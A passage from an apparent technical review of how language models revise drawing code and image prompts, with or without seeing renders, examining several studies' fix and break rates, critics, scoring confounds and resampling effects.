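A drawing of a cabin scores 99.6 if it matches "a cabin" better than it matches 996 of 1,000 object names. A picture unrelated to its caption would score 50 on average.

GPT-3.5's median percentile rose with revision and approached GPT-4's level after 20 rounds. Sharma and colleagues also had the model draw each concept 20 times from scratch and took the best picture, but the revision loop still scored higher. The comparison matched the number of drawings but not the number of tokens, though the selection method favoured the fresh drawings.

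Another weakness of the comparison is that every fresh drawing followed a plain request to draw the concept, whereas each revision followed a request for something better. Twenty fresh requests for an accurate and detailed drawing would have been a fairer control. Wording mattered for Davinci, which drew much better when the prompt included praise for its skill, although praise had less effect on the other two models.

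### Correcting errors or adding detail

The revision prompt described every drawing as inaccurate, including any that were already right. It therefore gave the model no information about the particular drawing, but the model also didn't have to detect errors. In the earlier formulas for detection and repair, this means that 100% of both right and wrong drafts were flagged. The loop could not stop too early by accepting a wrong drawing, but it also always sent correct drawings for revision.

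Sharma and colleagues never marked drawings as right or wrong, so their experiment doesn't measure how often revision fixed a wrong drawing or broke a right one. A median can also rise while many individual drawings get worse. Their supplement shows GPT-3.5 drawing a reasonable bucket and then spoiling it, and starting a bat over every few rounds. It never managed to draw a clothespin, and repeated revision didn't produce proper digits either.

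A second test in the same study suggests that these models would have struggled to find errors by reading the code. Paid online workers drew objects and scenes in two minutes each, using a simple tool that recorded their steps as Processing code. The models then had to pick what each program depicted from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 23.4% of 162 objects and 21.2% of 113 scenes. GPT-3.5 did no better on objects (22.8%) but reached 38.0% on scenes, well above chance.

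These figures probably understate how well a model can read its own drawing code. A model's own programs often have comments or variable names such as "roof" and "door", and the recorded sketches had none. Many of the sketches also showed their subjects in unusual ways. Still, a model that can't tell what a program draws is unlikely to identify what is wrong with it.

The models may instead have improved their drawings by recalling how the objects usually look. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to draw 100 common objects in Processing, upright or rotated, without using the language's rotation commands. They turned the rotated pictures upright before four people judged them.

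| Drawings that people accepted (%) | Upright | Upside down | Rotated 90° | Rotated 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Some of GPT-3.5's drop came from programs that no longer ran. GPT-4 mostly interpreted the instruction correctly, since it usually turned a test line as asked, but the objects it was asked to turn came out cruder or still upright. Turning the object should have mattered less if these models had calculated each shape's position from geometry, so they seem to have relied partly on familiar patterns for drawing upright objects. A prompt to "do better" could then bring a drawing closer to such a pattern, for instance by adding windows and a chimney to a house, without the model identifying any particular fault.

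Such additions would raise the CLIP score. CLIP is fairly good at recognizing what a drawing depicts. In the experiment with turned objects, its classifications matched people's on 84% of a sample of 240 images. It is much worse at recognizing how the parts fit together. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested it on images of two objects. Each image came with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time on three sets of images, where guessing would give 50%.

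The same weakness appears with SVG drawings. In *SVGFaith*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 1,842 test pairs in which one drawing met every requirement and the other broke one. CLIP and three similar measures each picked the right drawing at least 78.9% of the time when the two showed different objects, but none exceeded 67.2% when they differed in spatial relations or in which object had which colour. A revised drawing of a house could therefore score higher for adding a door and a chimney even though its roof still floats.

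Sharma and colleagues checked CLIP's rankings against people's choices between pairs of drawings and found a strong correlation of 0.82. But the p-value they report fits a sample of 36, which is the number of combinations of three models, four languages and three categories. The correlation is therefore probably between averages for those groups, and a measure can rank groups of drawings correctly without detecting a small repair to one drawing.

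The supplement's examples of shapes provide some evidence of real correction. Over several rounds, GPT-3.5 moved closer to the right number of lines for "four thin black lines and three dashed black lines", and improved the placement of a cyan square above a pink rectangle. Extra detail can't account for these changes. But there are only a handful of examples, and the supplement gives no count of how often such corrections happened. The loop probably corrected some simple arrangements and mostly made objects and scenes more recognisable. Planting a known fault in each program and counting how often revision removed it would have separated the two effects.

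### A house with a gap

A small constructed example shows what a blind reviser can and can't find. This SVG program draws a house from a rectangle and a triangle:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 120 120" xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg">
  <rect x="30" y="60" width="60" height="50" fill="tan"/>
  <polygon points="25,50 95,50 60,20" fill="brown"/>
</svg>
```

In SVG, y is measured downwards from the top of the canvas. The top edge of the wall is at y = 60, and the base of the roof runs from (25, 50) to (95, 50). The roof therefore floats 60 − 50 = 10 units above the wall. To close the gap, the model adds 10 to each of the roof's y-coordinates:

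```
<polygon points="25,60 95,60 60,30" fill="brown"/>
```

The wall doesn't change, and a second subtraction, 60 − 60 = 0, confirms the repair. The model can do this without the picture, but it needs to know that a roof should rest on its wall, which neither the request nor the program mentions.

Now suppose the model adds a sign to the wall:

```
<text x="34" y="90" font-size="10">Village hall</text>
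```

The text starts at x = 34 and the wall ends at x = 90, leaving 56 units. In Arial, the twelve characters take up about 48 units and fit. In Courier, where every character has the same width, they take up 72 and run 16 units past the wall. The program doesn't specify a font, so the renderer uses its default. Even a specified font may be missing from the computer that draws the picture. The model can make the text fit by reducing it to size 7, at which even Courier needs only about 50 units, but it can't tell whether the original sign overflowed. The repair prompt in *GVR-Coder* (2026), a system that revises SVG using visual feedback, lists text layout, overflow and clipping among the faults to fix.

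A model that revises drawing code without seeing the picture can check what the code states explicitly, such as counts, coordinates, colours and drawing order. It can't detect errors that are visible only in the render.

| Question about the picture | What a blind reviser can use |
|---|---|
| Are there three circles? | The number of circle elements, or the limit of the loop that draws them |
| Does the roof touch the wall? | The coordinates of the two edges |
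| Is the roof brown? | The fill colour |
| Does the wall hide the door? | The order of the elements, since SVG paints later ones on top |
| Does this outline look like a cat? | Points on a curve, from which the model has to imagine the shape |
| Does the sign fit on the wall? | Only an estimate, because the width depends on the font |

The cat's outline is a borderline case. The program specifies every point on the curve, so in principle a language model could work out the shape from the code, but doing so from a long list of points is hard.

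### How well models read drawing code

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models the code of 1,085 SVG pictures, without the renders, and asked 4,340 questions with four possible answers each. GPT-4o correctly answered 83% of the questions about colour, 70% about shape and 55% about number.

The score for counting was low even though the code lists every element. In an ordinary illustration, one visible object can consist of several elements, and a single path can draw several objects. Objects are easy to count in the code only when each has its own element, as with three circles. The digits that GPT-3.5 could not revise successfully were also hard to read. When Qiu and colleagues supplied 1,000 handwritten-style digits as SVG outlines, GPT-4o identified 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing.

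Code can be better evidence than the picture for quantities that the code states explicitly. In one example, two orange circles differ visibly in size, but the circles around them make the picture resemble a well-known optical illusion. OpenAI's o1 model misjudged the sizes from the image but got them right from the code, where it could compare the numbers.

Models have become much better at reading drawing code since then, so the near-chance recognition scores of the Vision Check-up are out of date. In *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026), the best scores from SVG code alone were 93.7% on questions about what a graphic depicts and 87.0% on questions about its precise visual properties. More recently, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra met 83.0% of checklist items when it drew without seeing its renders and 85.6% when it could see them, though it answered only 69.0% of questions correctly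 from SVG code.

A model that reads a program well can still repair it badly. *Graphic-Design-Bench* also found that leading models fell noticeably short of perfect repair when fixing bugs in SVG code. Small reading errors add up over a long program. If a model judged each precise property correctly 87% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would judge ten properties without a mistake only about a quarter of the time. Some mistakes would be missed faults, and others would be false alarms that lead the model to change a correct part of the drawing.

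## Revising drawing code after looking at the rendered picture

A model that sees the rendered picture can check details that it could only estimate from the code. If the renderer draws the sign "Village hall" in Courier, for example, the picture shows its last three letters hanging past the wall of the house. The model still has to notice the problem, find the line of code that draws the sign, and change that line without damaging the rest of the drawing.

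### From error message to edit

With a renderer in the loop, the procedure looks like this, where x is the request and y the current program:

```
y = draft(x)
repeat up to T times:
    error, picture = run(y)
    if error:
        y = repair(x, y, error)
    else:
        last_good = y
        faults = compare(x, y, picture)
        if no faults: return y
        y = revise(x, y, faults)
return y if it runs, otherwise last_good
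```

An ordinary interpreter or renderer runs the program, and the model does every other step. The variable *last_good* holds the most recent version that produced a picture, so the user still has a drawing if a revision contains a syntax error.

The simplest failures to fix are those that produce an error message, since the message often includes the line at fault. In *VisCoder2*, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of repair on 888 tasks in eight drawing languages, including LaTeX and LilyPond, a language for sheet music. After several rounds of running and repairing, a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained for the purpose produced code that ran in 82.4% of tasks, about the same as GPT-4.1. But code that runs can still draw the wrong thing, and some chart-drawing models can repair a crash but fail to improve code that already runs.

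Once the program runs, the model compares the picture with the request. If the text on a sign is too large, the fix is easy, because the program has only one text element and the model can reduce its font size. In a drawing with hundreds of paths, it is much harder to tell which path produced a stray line.

Some errors are also hard to see in the picture. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents that use professional engineering software, points out that a render lets an agent check the shape of a feature but can't confirm that its depths and angles are exact. A roof half a unit too high may look fine in the picture, but subtracting the coordinates in the code reveals the gap. A critic therefore does best with both the program and its render.

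### AgentDrawBench

Zhou and colleagues measured how much seeing the render helps a strong model. Their benchmark, AgentDrawBench, has 200 prompts, ranging from photographic scenes and people to posters and diagrams. GPT-6 Astra drew each one by writing JavaScript for a Canvas 2D surface that kept its contents between turns. The instructions were to work from the background forwards in a few substantial scripts. The model had up to 12 turns and could stop earlier by replying that it was done. After every drawing turn, it received an image of the canvas in one condition and only the text results of running its code in the other.

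A vision-language model then answered yes, no or unclear to each checklist question, and only a yes counted. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.0% without seeing its renders and 85.6% with them, so seeing the renders removed about 15% of the failures.

That comparison doesn't yield a fix rate or a break rate, because the two conditions were separate runs and not revisions of the same drafts. The agent also saw the canvas while it was still drawing, so some of the gain may come from placing later objects better and some from repairing earlier ones.

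The blind agent also had more information than the blind reviser of the house, because JavaScript can measure text before drawing it. In one run with renders, the agent was making a mock social-media post and first measured the headline in two fonts. It got widths of 583.8 and 581.2 pixels and compared them with the column it had planned. A blind agent can get these measurements too, because they are returned as text. This may be one reason the gap between the conditions is so small.

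More rounds of revision added little. Zhou and colleagues gave the agent four times the standard budget, counting each output token as five input tokens, and raised the limit to 48 responses. If the agent declared itself finished early, the program asked it to keep refining the same canvas. The checklist score rose from 85.6% to 86.8%. When a judge model compared the longer runs with the standard ones, the longer runs had a win rate of 50.5%, counting ties as half a win. Either the extra work changed little that the judge noticed, or over-editing spoiled about as much as the revisions improved. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether using the same budget for several fresh drawings would have worked better.

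Splitting the earlier comparison with image generators by type of picture shows where drawing code could improve. The first three columns of numbers are checklist scores, and the last shows how often the judge preferred the code drawing to GPT-image-1's picture.

| Type of picture | GPT-6 Astra, Canvas 2D (%) | GPT-image-1 (%) | GPT-image-2 (%) | Code preferred to GPT-image-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
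| Scenes | 76.5 | 76.8 | 85.4 | 13.0 |
| People and organic subjects | 81.1 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 6.0 |
| Objects and 3D | 82.0 | 67.1 | 87.0 | 24.4 |
| Stylized illustration | 88.5 | 74.7 | 92.4 | 35.2 |
| Design and symbolic | 94.6 | 58.1 | 94.4 | 92.0 |
| All | 85.8 | 68.8 | 90.7 | 47.7 |

On pictures of people, the code drawings met as many checklist items as GPT-image-1's pictures, but the judge almost always preferred GPT-image-1's. Weaknesses in anatomy and materials may explain this preference. The code drawings won 77.6% of comparisons on typography, but only 15.4% on anatomy and 13.1% on materials such as skin or metal. A critic may notice that a face looks flat, but a few more lines of Canvas 2D code won't give it convincing skin. On posters and diagrams, the drafts already met nearly every requirement, so revision had few failures to fix.

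A further experiment compared how well the model could answer questions from a program and from its render. The agent redrew 200 images as SVG before seeing the questions about them. It then answered one multiple-choice question per image in fresh sessions. It was right on 74.0% of questions with the original image, 69.0% with only the SVG code and 65.0% with only the render. In one example, it counted three buttons in a photograph of a garment but correctly counted four in its own code, where each button was a separate mark.

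The four-point lead of code over render is weak evidence that the model answers more accurately from code. The model answered 19 questions correctly only from the code and 11 only from the render, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about one time in five. Still, the result is another reason to keep showing the critic the program once the render is available.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most of their component tests with a single agent, and that most scores came from automated judges with limited human checking. They measured the 2.6-point gain from seeing renders only with GPT-6 Astra and one drawing interface.

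### Small models and broken files

With much smaller models, the loop can make drawings much worse. In *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs*, Perlman, Beetham and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models wrote SVG from a text prompt, received their code and its render, and then changed the drawing as they saw fit. They received no outside critique, so they relied on their own feedback.

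Perlman and colleagues compared a single draft with three forms of revision. In the least restricted, the model rewrote the entire file at each step, for up to ten steps. In the second, it wrote a snippet of SVG to add or replace one element. In the third, it gave only an element's parameters, such as a rectangle's position, width and colour, and the surrounding program wrote the SVG. The two local methods allowed up to 20 steps. These are the averages for the two models on text prompts, without restrictions on the code they could write.

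| Method | Files that compile (%) | Match with prompt (CLIP) | Aesthetic score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 83.7 | 0.255 | 4.655 | 1,400 |
| Rewriting the whole file | 47.5 | 0.246 | 4.560 | 4,800 |
| Writing a snippet | 18.0 | 0.205 | 4.415 | 7,900 |
| Setting parameters | 78.5 | 0.226 | 4.480 | 3,300 |

Whole-file rewriting cut the share of usable files from 84% to 48%, and neither visual score improved. Over ten rewrites, a 5.5% chance each time of permanently breaking a working file would be enough to explain the drop. Falling back to the last version that compiled would avoid most of these losses, and it wouldn't require the model's judgement because running the file reveals the failure.

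The visual scores are harder to interpret because Perlman and colleagues calculated them only for files that compiled. Suppose 84 of 100 drafts compile, half of them simple pictures that score 0.28 and half complicated ones that score 0.23, for an average of 0.255. Suppose rewriting then breaks 36 of these files and leaves the other pictures unchanged. The average of the remaining 48 rises to 0.274 if the broken files are all complicated and falls to 0.236 if they are all simple. The reported 0.246 lies between these values, so we can't tell from it whether the surviving pictures improved.

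When the task was to redraw a given image as SVG, whole-file rewriting improved one measure of visual distance from 0.396 to 0.372 (lower is closer). But only 11% of the rewritten files compiled, compared with 63% of single drafts, and those may have been the easiest images. Comparing only the requests that compiled under both methods would remove this bias, and reporting the compile rate as well would show how often each method failed.

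### Whole rewrites compared with local edits

Rewriting the whole file lets the model reorganise a bad layout, but the model must also reproduce everything that was already right. A local edit leaves the rest of the code alone, so it should break less. When Perlman and colleagues' models redrew images, 50.0% of files compiled with the snippet method and 65.0% with the parameter method, compared with 11.3% for whole rewrites. On text prompts, however, the snippet method had the lowest compile rate.

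The output format may explain part of this, because the models had to put each snippet inside a structured message, and smaller models often get such messages wrong. When Perlman and colleagues restricted the output to a grammar of valid code, the compile rate for snippets rose from 18.0% to 51.2% on text prompts but fell from 50.0% to 37.5% on images. Setting parameters avoids most of the syntax, and its compile rate stayed close to that of a single draft. The local methods also built each picture one action at a time, so they could run out of steps on a complicated drawing. These figures are weaker evidence about editing a finished draft, which is a different task.

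In *Figures as Programs*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe FigTree, a system that makes local edits to finished pieces of a drawing. It divides a scientific figure into regions and writes a short SVG program for each. A critic looks at the program and the render together and reports each defect, the element responsible and a suggested repair. The drawing model changes only that element, for up to three rounds. Removing this loop lowered the average score from 8.38 to 7.86 on a ten-point scale. Rendering quality fell the most, by 0.89 points, while the content score fell by 0.16.

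FigTree doesn't rely on a model's own feedback, since the critic was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the drawing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. FigTree also gives the critic a checklist of common defects and repairs, learned from earlier figures. Without the checklist, the average fell to 4.43, far below the 7.86 for the system with no critic. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the checklist helps the critic find errors. If the checklist has no other role in the system, these averages also imply that the critic did much more harm than good without it.

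Even a small change in the code can alter a large part of the picture. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this visual repair coupling in *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation*. In their example, a model trying to move a grey bar into the right section of a web page also changed the scale of the page, the length of the bar and a background colour. Web pages are especially prone to this because the browser positions many elements relative to one another. In the SVG house, by contrast, each shape has its own coordinates, so lowering the roof moves nothing else.

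In *LiveWorkspace*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted both the errors that revision fixed and the new ones it introduced. GPT-5.2 had one round to make a web page look more like a target screenshot. Every condition started from the same draft but gave the model different feedback. In some conditions, the researchers' software converted the target and the current page into structured descriptions of every visible element, listed the differences, and identified the code behind each one.

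| Feedback | Faults repaired (%) | Elements newly at fault per page | Score after revision (draft 91.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 34.0 | 14.6 | 91.6 |
| Descriptions of target and current page | 11.8 | 2.4 | 90.0 |
| Descriptions and a list of differences | 46.3 | 4.9 | 91.9 |
| The same, with the code behind each element | 53.8 | 5.1 | 93.1 |

With screenshots alone, GPT-5.2 repaired a third of the faults but damaged so many other elements that the page barely improved. Giving it code locations raised the repair rate by 7.5 points, even though they were judged useful for only 73.2% of elements in a manual check. Listing the differences raised the rate by 34.5 points. GPT-5.2 thus seems to have struggled more with finding the differences than with tracing them to the code. The repair rate somewhat favours the list, because the same software produced the list and counted the repairs.

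This doesn't test a model's own feedback either, because software wrote the list of differences and the target screenshot, though part of the request, also serves as a reference picture. A model given only the words "a house with a sign" must decide what the picture should look like before it can find a difference.

### Web pages revised from screenshots

In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) worked without a target picture. They had a model write a web page for each of 600 real requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at a screenshot of the page and criticised the layout, colours, spacing and missing elements. The model that had written the page read this critique alongside its code, turned it into a combined critique, and rewrote the whole page. The cycle ran three times.

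A judge model scored every version from 1 to 10, averaging two scores based on the screenshot and two based on the code.

| Model writing the page | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best version of each page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.69 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 7.82 | 7.86 | 8.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.40 |

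Only the bottom row tests a model's own feedback, since Sonnet wrote both the pages and all the critiques. Its score rose by 0.37 points in the first round, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. The total gain of 6.1% is evidence that a model can improve its own visual work on average. But the three rounds used about 20 times as many tokens as the draft, and Sansford and colleagues didn't compare the result with fresh drafts using the same number of tokens.

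The 10.8% gain also reported for Sonnet comes from the last column. There the judge picked the highest-scoring version of each page, so its verdict served as an external label. Choosing the highest of four somewhat random scores would produce an apparent gain even if all four versions were equally good. The judge agreed with people's preferences on 69.5% of 200 pairs of pages and disagreed on 22.0%, so its scores contain a good deal of error.

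The same problem weakens another result that Sansford and colleagues report, that the best version came after at least one revision for 86% of Sonnet's tasks. Random scores would produce a figure of 75%, because three of the four versions are revisions. The researchers' procedure also gave ties to the later version, which raises the figure further.

It is also unclear how much of Sonnet's improvement came from looking at the page. By the third round, its score for how well the code met the request had risen by 10.7%, but its score for how well the screenshot met the request by only 2.2%. Distill-Qwen-14B, which started from much weaker pages, gained 9.2% on the code score and 16.8% on the screenshot score.

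When Distill-Qwen-14B revised its pages without any critique, its score rose by just 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one round with critiques. But this control removed both the screenshot and the stronger model's advice. Sansford and colleagues report no such control for Sonnet, which would have shown whether a model's own visual critique helps more than simply asking it for a better page.

### Why looking helps in some experiments and not in others

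Model strength only partly explains why GPT-6 Astra improved slightly while the Qwen models produced broken files, because capable models also differ in how well they use pictures. When agents in *EngiWorld* could view images of their unfinished work, Gemini 3.7 Flash did better and Kimi K3 did worse. In *VibePrevisBench* (2026), a test of 3D scenes, replacing every image with a text placeholder changed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average score by 0.8 points. That comparison covered only eight tasks, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

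Showing a model its unfinished drawing can make the result worse. In *Render-in-the-Loop*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL draw SVG in steps and showed them the partial canvas after each one. Neither model improved consistently, and both often did worse than when they wrote the whole file at once. The visual distance between GPT-5's drawings and the target illustrations rose from 0.345 to 0.388. The paper concludes that models without special training struggle to relate a half-finished picture to the next piece of code.

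Perlman and colleagues suspected that the small Qwen models had a similar weakness and could not link a visible fault to the SVG code behind it. Having a critique model turn the picture into instructions may help. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026), a separate study of interactive web pages, did this for Qwen3.5-9B. Removing both the browser's output and a score based on it lowered the measure of visual quality from 58.05 to 54.34. According to the study, the critique model's ability limits how far the pages can improve.

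The quality of the first draft also affects whether revision helps. Xiong and colleagues had six models revise web pages from three test sets for ten rounds, with a target screenshot in view. All three Qwen models improved on all three sets, by 1.0 to 6.4 points out of 100. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mostly started from better pages, and in four of their six tests they scored lower after the ten rounds than on their first drafts. This is what the break-even rule predicts for better drafts.

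Models that start with the same score can still end up with different ones after revision. On the hardest set, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both began at 79.8, but after ten rounds GPT-5.4 had lost 1.8 points and Claude had gained 0.3.

Qwen3.5-9B improved its web pages in Xiong and colleagues' tests but broke many SVG files in Perlman and colleagues' tests, where its results were averaged with those of its 27-billion-parameter relative. Xiong and colleagues' tests included a target screenshot, which made faults easier to find. Browsers will also usually display a web page with an unclosed tag, whereas the same mistake makes a standalone SVG file invalid. Some of the damage that Perlman and colleagues recorded may therefore be due to SVG's strict syntax rather than the model's judgement of the picture.

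## Revising text-to-image prompts

An agent using a text-to-image generator controls only the prompt, and the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the prompt as a guide. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so the picture is G(P, s), where G is the generator, P is the prompt and s is the seed.

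Because of this randomness, a correct prompt can produce the wrong picture, and the agent may then rewrite wording that was fine. A pointless rewrite can also produce the right picture by luck, and the agent or the experimenter may then credit the new wording.

### Faults that rewording can fix, and faults it can't

Some faults begin in the prompt, and better wording can remove them.

| Fault in the prompt | Example | Possible rewording |
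|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "A mouse" could be an animal or a computer mouse | Name the one the user means |
| Omission | "A car on a road" leaves out the model, colour and surroundings | Add the details that matter |
| Conflict | A green chameleon on brown leaves should be "perfectly camouflaged" | Match the animal's colour to the leaves |
| Unfamiliar term | The generator doesn't know the yoga term "mountain pose" | Describe the position of the body |
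| Negation | "No bananas" produces bananas | Ask for an empty plate with no other objects |

The first two examples come from *SIDiffAgent* (Garg, Singh and Nayak, 2026), the third from *GenAgent*, and the last two from *Idea2Img* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

In *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reword the prompt according to the type of error in the first picture. Their system splits the request into separate statements, and a vision-language model marks each one as correct, absent or wrong in the picture. If a count is wrong, the system gives the number as both a word and a digit and asks for space between the objects. If a position is wrong, it adds clear reference points. If text is illegible, it quotes the exact string, and if an object is missing, it asks for the object in the foreground. It then merges these repairs into one prompt and generates one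 more picture.

The final pictures met 76.4% of the statements on one of two test sets, averaged over four generators. An earlier system, VisualPrompter, which expands the prompt in much the same way whatever the fault, reached 70.8%. Some of this lead comes from the scoring, because the new system kept its second picture only if a judge model scored it above the first, and the same judge produced the final scores. When four other judges scored the pictures, the average lead across both test sets shrank from about 4.1 points to between 2.4 and 3.2.

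Adding detail to a prompt for its own sake can make the results much worse. In the same experiment, images that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, made from the users' original prompts met 61.7% of the statements. This fell to 38.2% when the prompts were first rewritten by BeautifulPrompt, a program that embellishes prompts to make pictures more attractive.

Other faults lie in the generator. Garg and colleagues give the example of wall clocks, which their generator can draw only with the hands at ten past ten. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Pictures*, measured such limits with visual puzzles whose answers are pictures. They paired the reasoning model Qwen3.5 with two generators and compared pictures made directly from the puzzle with pictures made from a correct description of the answer. The correct description raised Emu3.5's score from 32.8 to 52.0 out of 100.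 Qwen-Image-Edit's score went from 37.3 to 39.0, a change within the margin of error. Revising the prompt can't help much when a generator fails even with a correct description of the answer.

A simple way to tell whether a fault comes from chance, the wording or the generator is to run the unchanged prompt several times. If some of the pictures are right, the generator can produce what the prompt describes, and another draw may be enough. If all of them share a fault, rewording is worth trying, and if the fault persists across several wordings, the generator is the likely cause. The test needs a fair number of pictures, because a prompt that fails eight times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 31% at the usual 95% confidence level.

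### Idea2Img and GenAgent

Idea2Img is an early version of the loop. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, wrote several prompts for a user's idea, and the generator made a picture from each. GPT-4V then chose the best picture, so that the revision would not be based on one unusually bad result. It described how that picture differed from the idea and wrote a new set of prompts. GPT-4V also had a record of earlier prompts, pictures and critiques, from which it could learn how the generator tended to respond. When a prompt containing "mountain pose" produced a picture of a different pose, for example, GPT-4V used this record to suggest that the generator might not interpret the term correctly.

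Yang and colleagues tested the loop on 104 ideas, 71 of which included at least one reference picture. For each idea, people chose between a picture from a human-written prompt, the best picture from the first round and the best picture after up to three rounds. With the generator SDXL, they preferred the human-written prompt for 14 ideas, the first round for 31 and the full loop for 59. With the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5, the numbers were 9, 45 and 50, so people chose the full loop only slightly more often than the first round. Yang and colleagues suspect that stronger generators gain more because they follow the revised prompts better.

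In GenAgent, from January 2026, a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, runs the loop of prompting, judging and rewriting described earlier. It is a small vision-language model with extra training for this task. It reasons about what the user wants before writing the first prompt, and rereads that reasoning when it judges the picture. If the picture falls short, it lists what is wrong and reasons again before rewriting the prompt. In the chameleon example, it judged that green on brown contradicted "perfectly camouflaged" and rewrote the prompt so that the colours and textures matched.

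In the main results, FLUX.1-dev generates at most two pictures per request, which allows one reflection. For the middle column of figures, the trained model rewrites the prompt once without seeing any picture.

| Test | Generator alone | One rewrite, no reflection | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval++ (following instructions on colour, number, size and position) | 0.325 | 0.482 | 0.561 |
| WISE (requests that need world knowledge) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
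| Imagine (surreal combinations) | 6.072 | 6.408 | 6.825 |

The total gain on GenEval++ is 23.6 points, of which the first rewrite contributes 15.7 and reflection 7.9, or about a third. Reflection accounts for a seventh of the gain on WISE and just over half on Imagine. The GenEval++ scores are consistent with a set of 280 prompts, so reflection added a net 22 successful pictures there. The same model without the extra training gained 0.36 points from reflection, or one picture. About half of its final prompts differed from the user's wording by five words or fewer.

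A third picture added less than the second, which the paper partly attributes to the generator's limits. It also describes a failure called over-reflection, in which an ambiguous request leads the model to switch back and forth between acceptable interpretations.

The trained model also worked with a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, and raised its GenEval++ score from 0.668 to 0.725, though results got worse on some types of prompt. On prompts about several counts at once, the number of correct pictures rose from 22 to 30 out of 40, but on prompts about colour alone it fell from 35 to 31. That drop of four pictures could be chance, or the agent may have rewritten prompts that the generator already handled well.

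### How a new seed can pass for a better prompt

GenAgent's gain from reflection could also come from resampling. Each revised prompt produces a new random sample from the generator, and the agent requests one only when it judges the first image unsatisfactory. Retrying rejected images in this way can improve results even if the prompt stays the same.

Suppose a prompt gives a right picture with probability p. The critic accepts a share w of wrong pictures and rejects a share r of right ones. Whenever it rejects a picture, the loop runs the same prompt with a new seed and returns the second picture. It repairs a wrong picture with probability (1 − w)p and spoils a right one with probability r(1 − p). Putting these fix and break rates into the earlier formula for the change in accuracy gives

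```
change = (1 - p)(1 - w)p - p·r(1 - p)
       = p(1 - p)(1 - w - r)
```

Accuracy rises whenever the critic rejects wrong pictures more often than right ones. With p = 50%, w = 30% and r = 10%, it rises from 50% to 65% even though the prompt stays the same. Comparing the loop with a single picture therefore can't show whether rewriting the prompt helps.

After GenAgent's first rewrite, 145 of the 280 GenEval++ pictures were wrong. Reflection was followed by a net gain of 22 correct pictures, or 15% of those 145, and new seeds alone could plausibly produce that gain. Running the first rewritten prompt again whenever the agent rejects its picture would show whether reflection adds anything beyond a second try, but GenAgent's comparisons don't include this control.

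New random seeds raise the average quality of the final picture only if the loop selects among the pictures, by stopping at an acceptable one, keeping the best so far or picking the best of a batch. A loop that always returns the newest picture gains nothing from new seeds alone, because on average the last picture is no better than the first. Idea2Img's older result with SDXL is therefore in one respect better evidence for rewriting prompts. Each round ended with the best picture from that round's batch, so if the loop ran all its rounds, the first-round and final pictures were selected in the same way.

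### Checklists and new seeds in RAISE

*RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the request into a checklist and compares the results with those from a large number of new seeds. One vision-language model, Mistral-Small-3.2, is given three sets of instructions. As analyser, it lists the requirements and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether there are exactly three cups. As verifier, it answers the questions from the picture, with help from other programs that caption the picture, locate objects and estimate how far away they are. If it can't determine whether a requirement is met, it must answer no.

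When rewriting a prompt, the model plans a change for each unmet requirement and leaves the met ones alone. The new prompt must differ substantially from the current one, which has already failed. The system makes eight pictures per round for up to four rounds. In the first two rounds, half of the pictures use the user's original prompt with new seeds and half use a rewritten prompt. In later rounds, the system uses rewritten prompts and also corrects the best picture directly with an editing model. A separate, smaller model trained to score pictures chooses the best one, so the system doesn't rely only on the agent's own feedback.

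The test was GenEval, which has 553 prompts and is older and easier than GenEval++. An object detector checks the pictures. The second and third columns of figures give results for two earlier methods that also use FLUX.1-dev.

| Type of prompt | One picture | 32 seeds | 32 pictures, seeds and rewriting | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
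| Counting | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Position | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Matching attributes to objects | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Average pictures per prompt | 1 | 32 | 32 | 18.6 |

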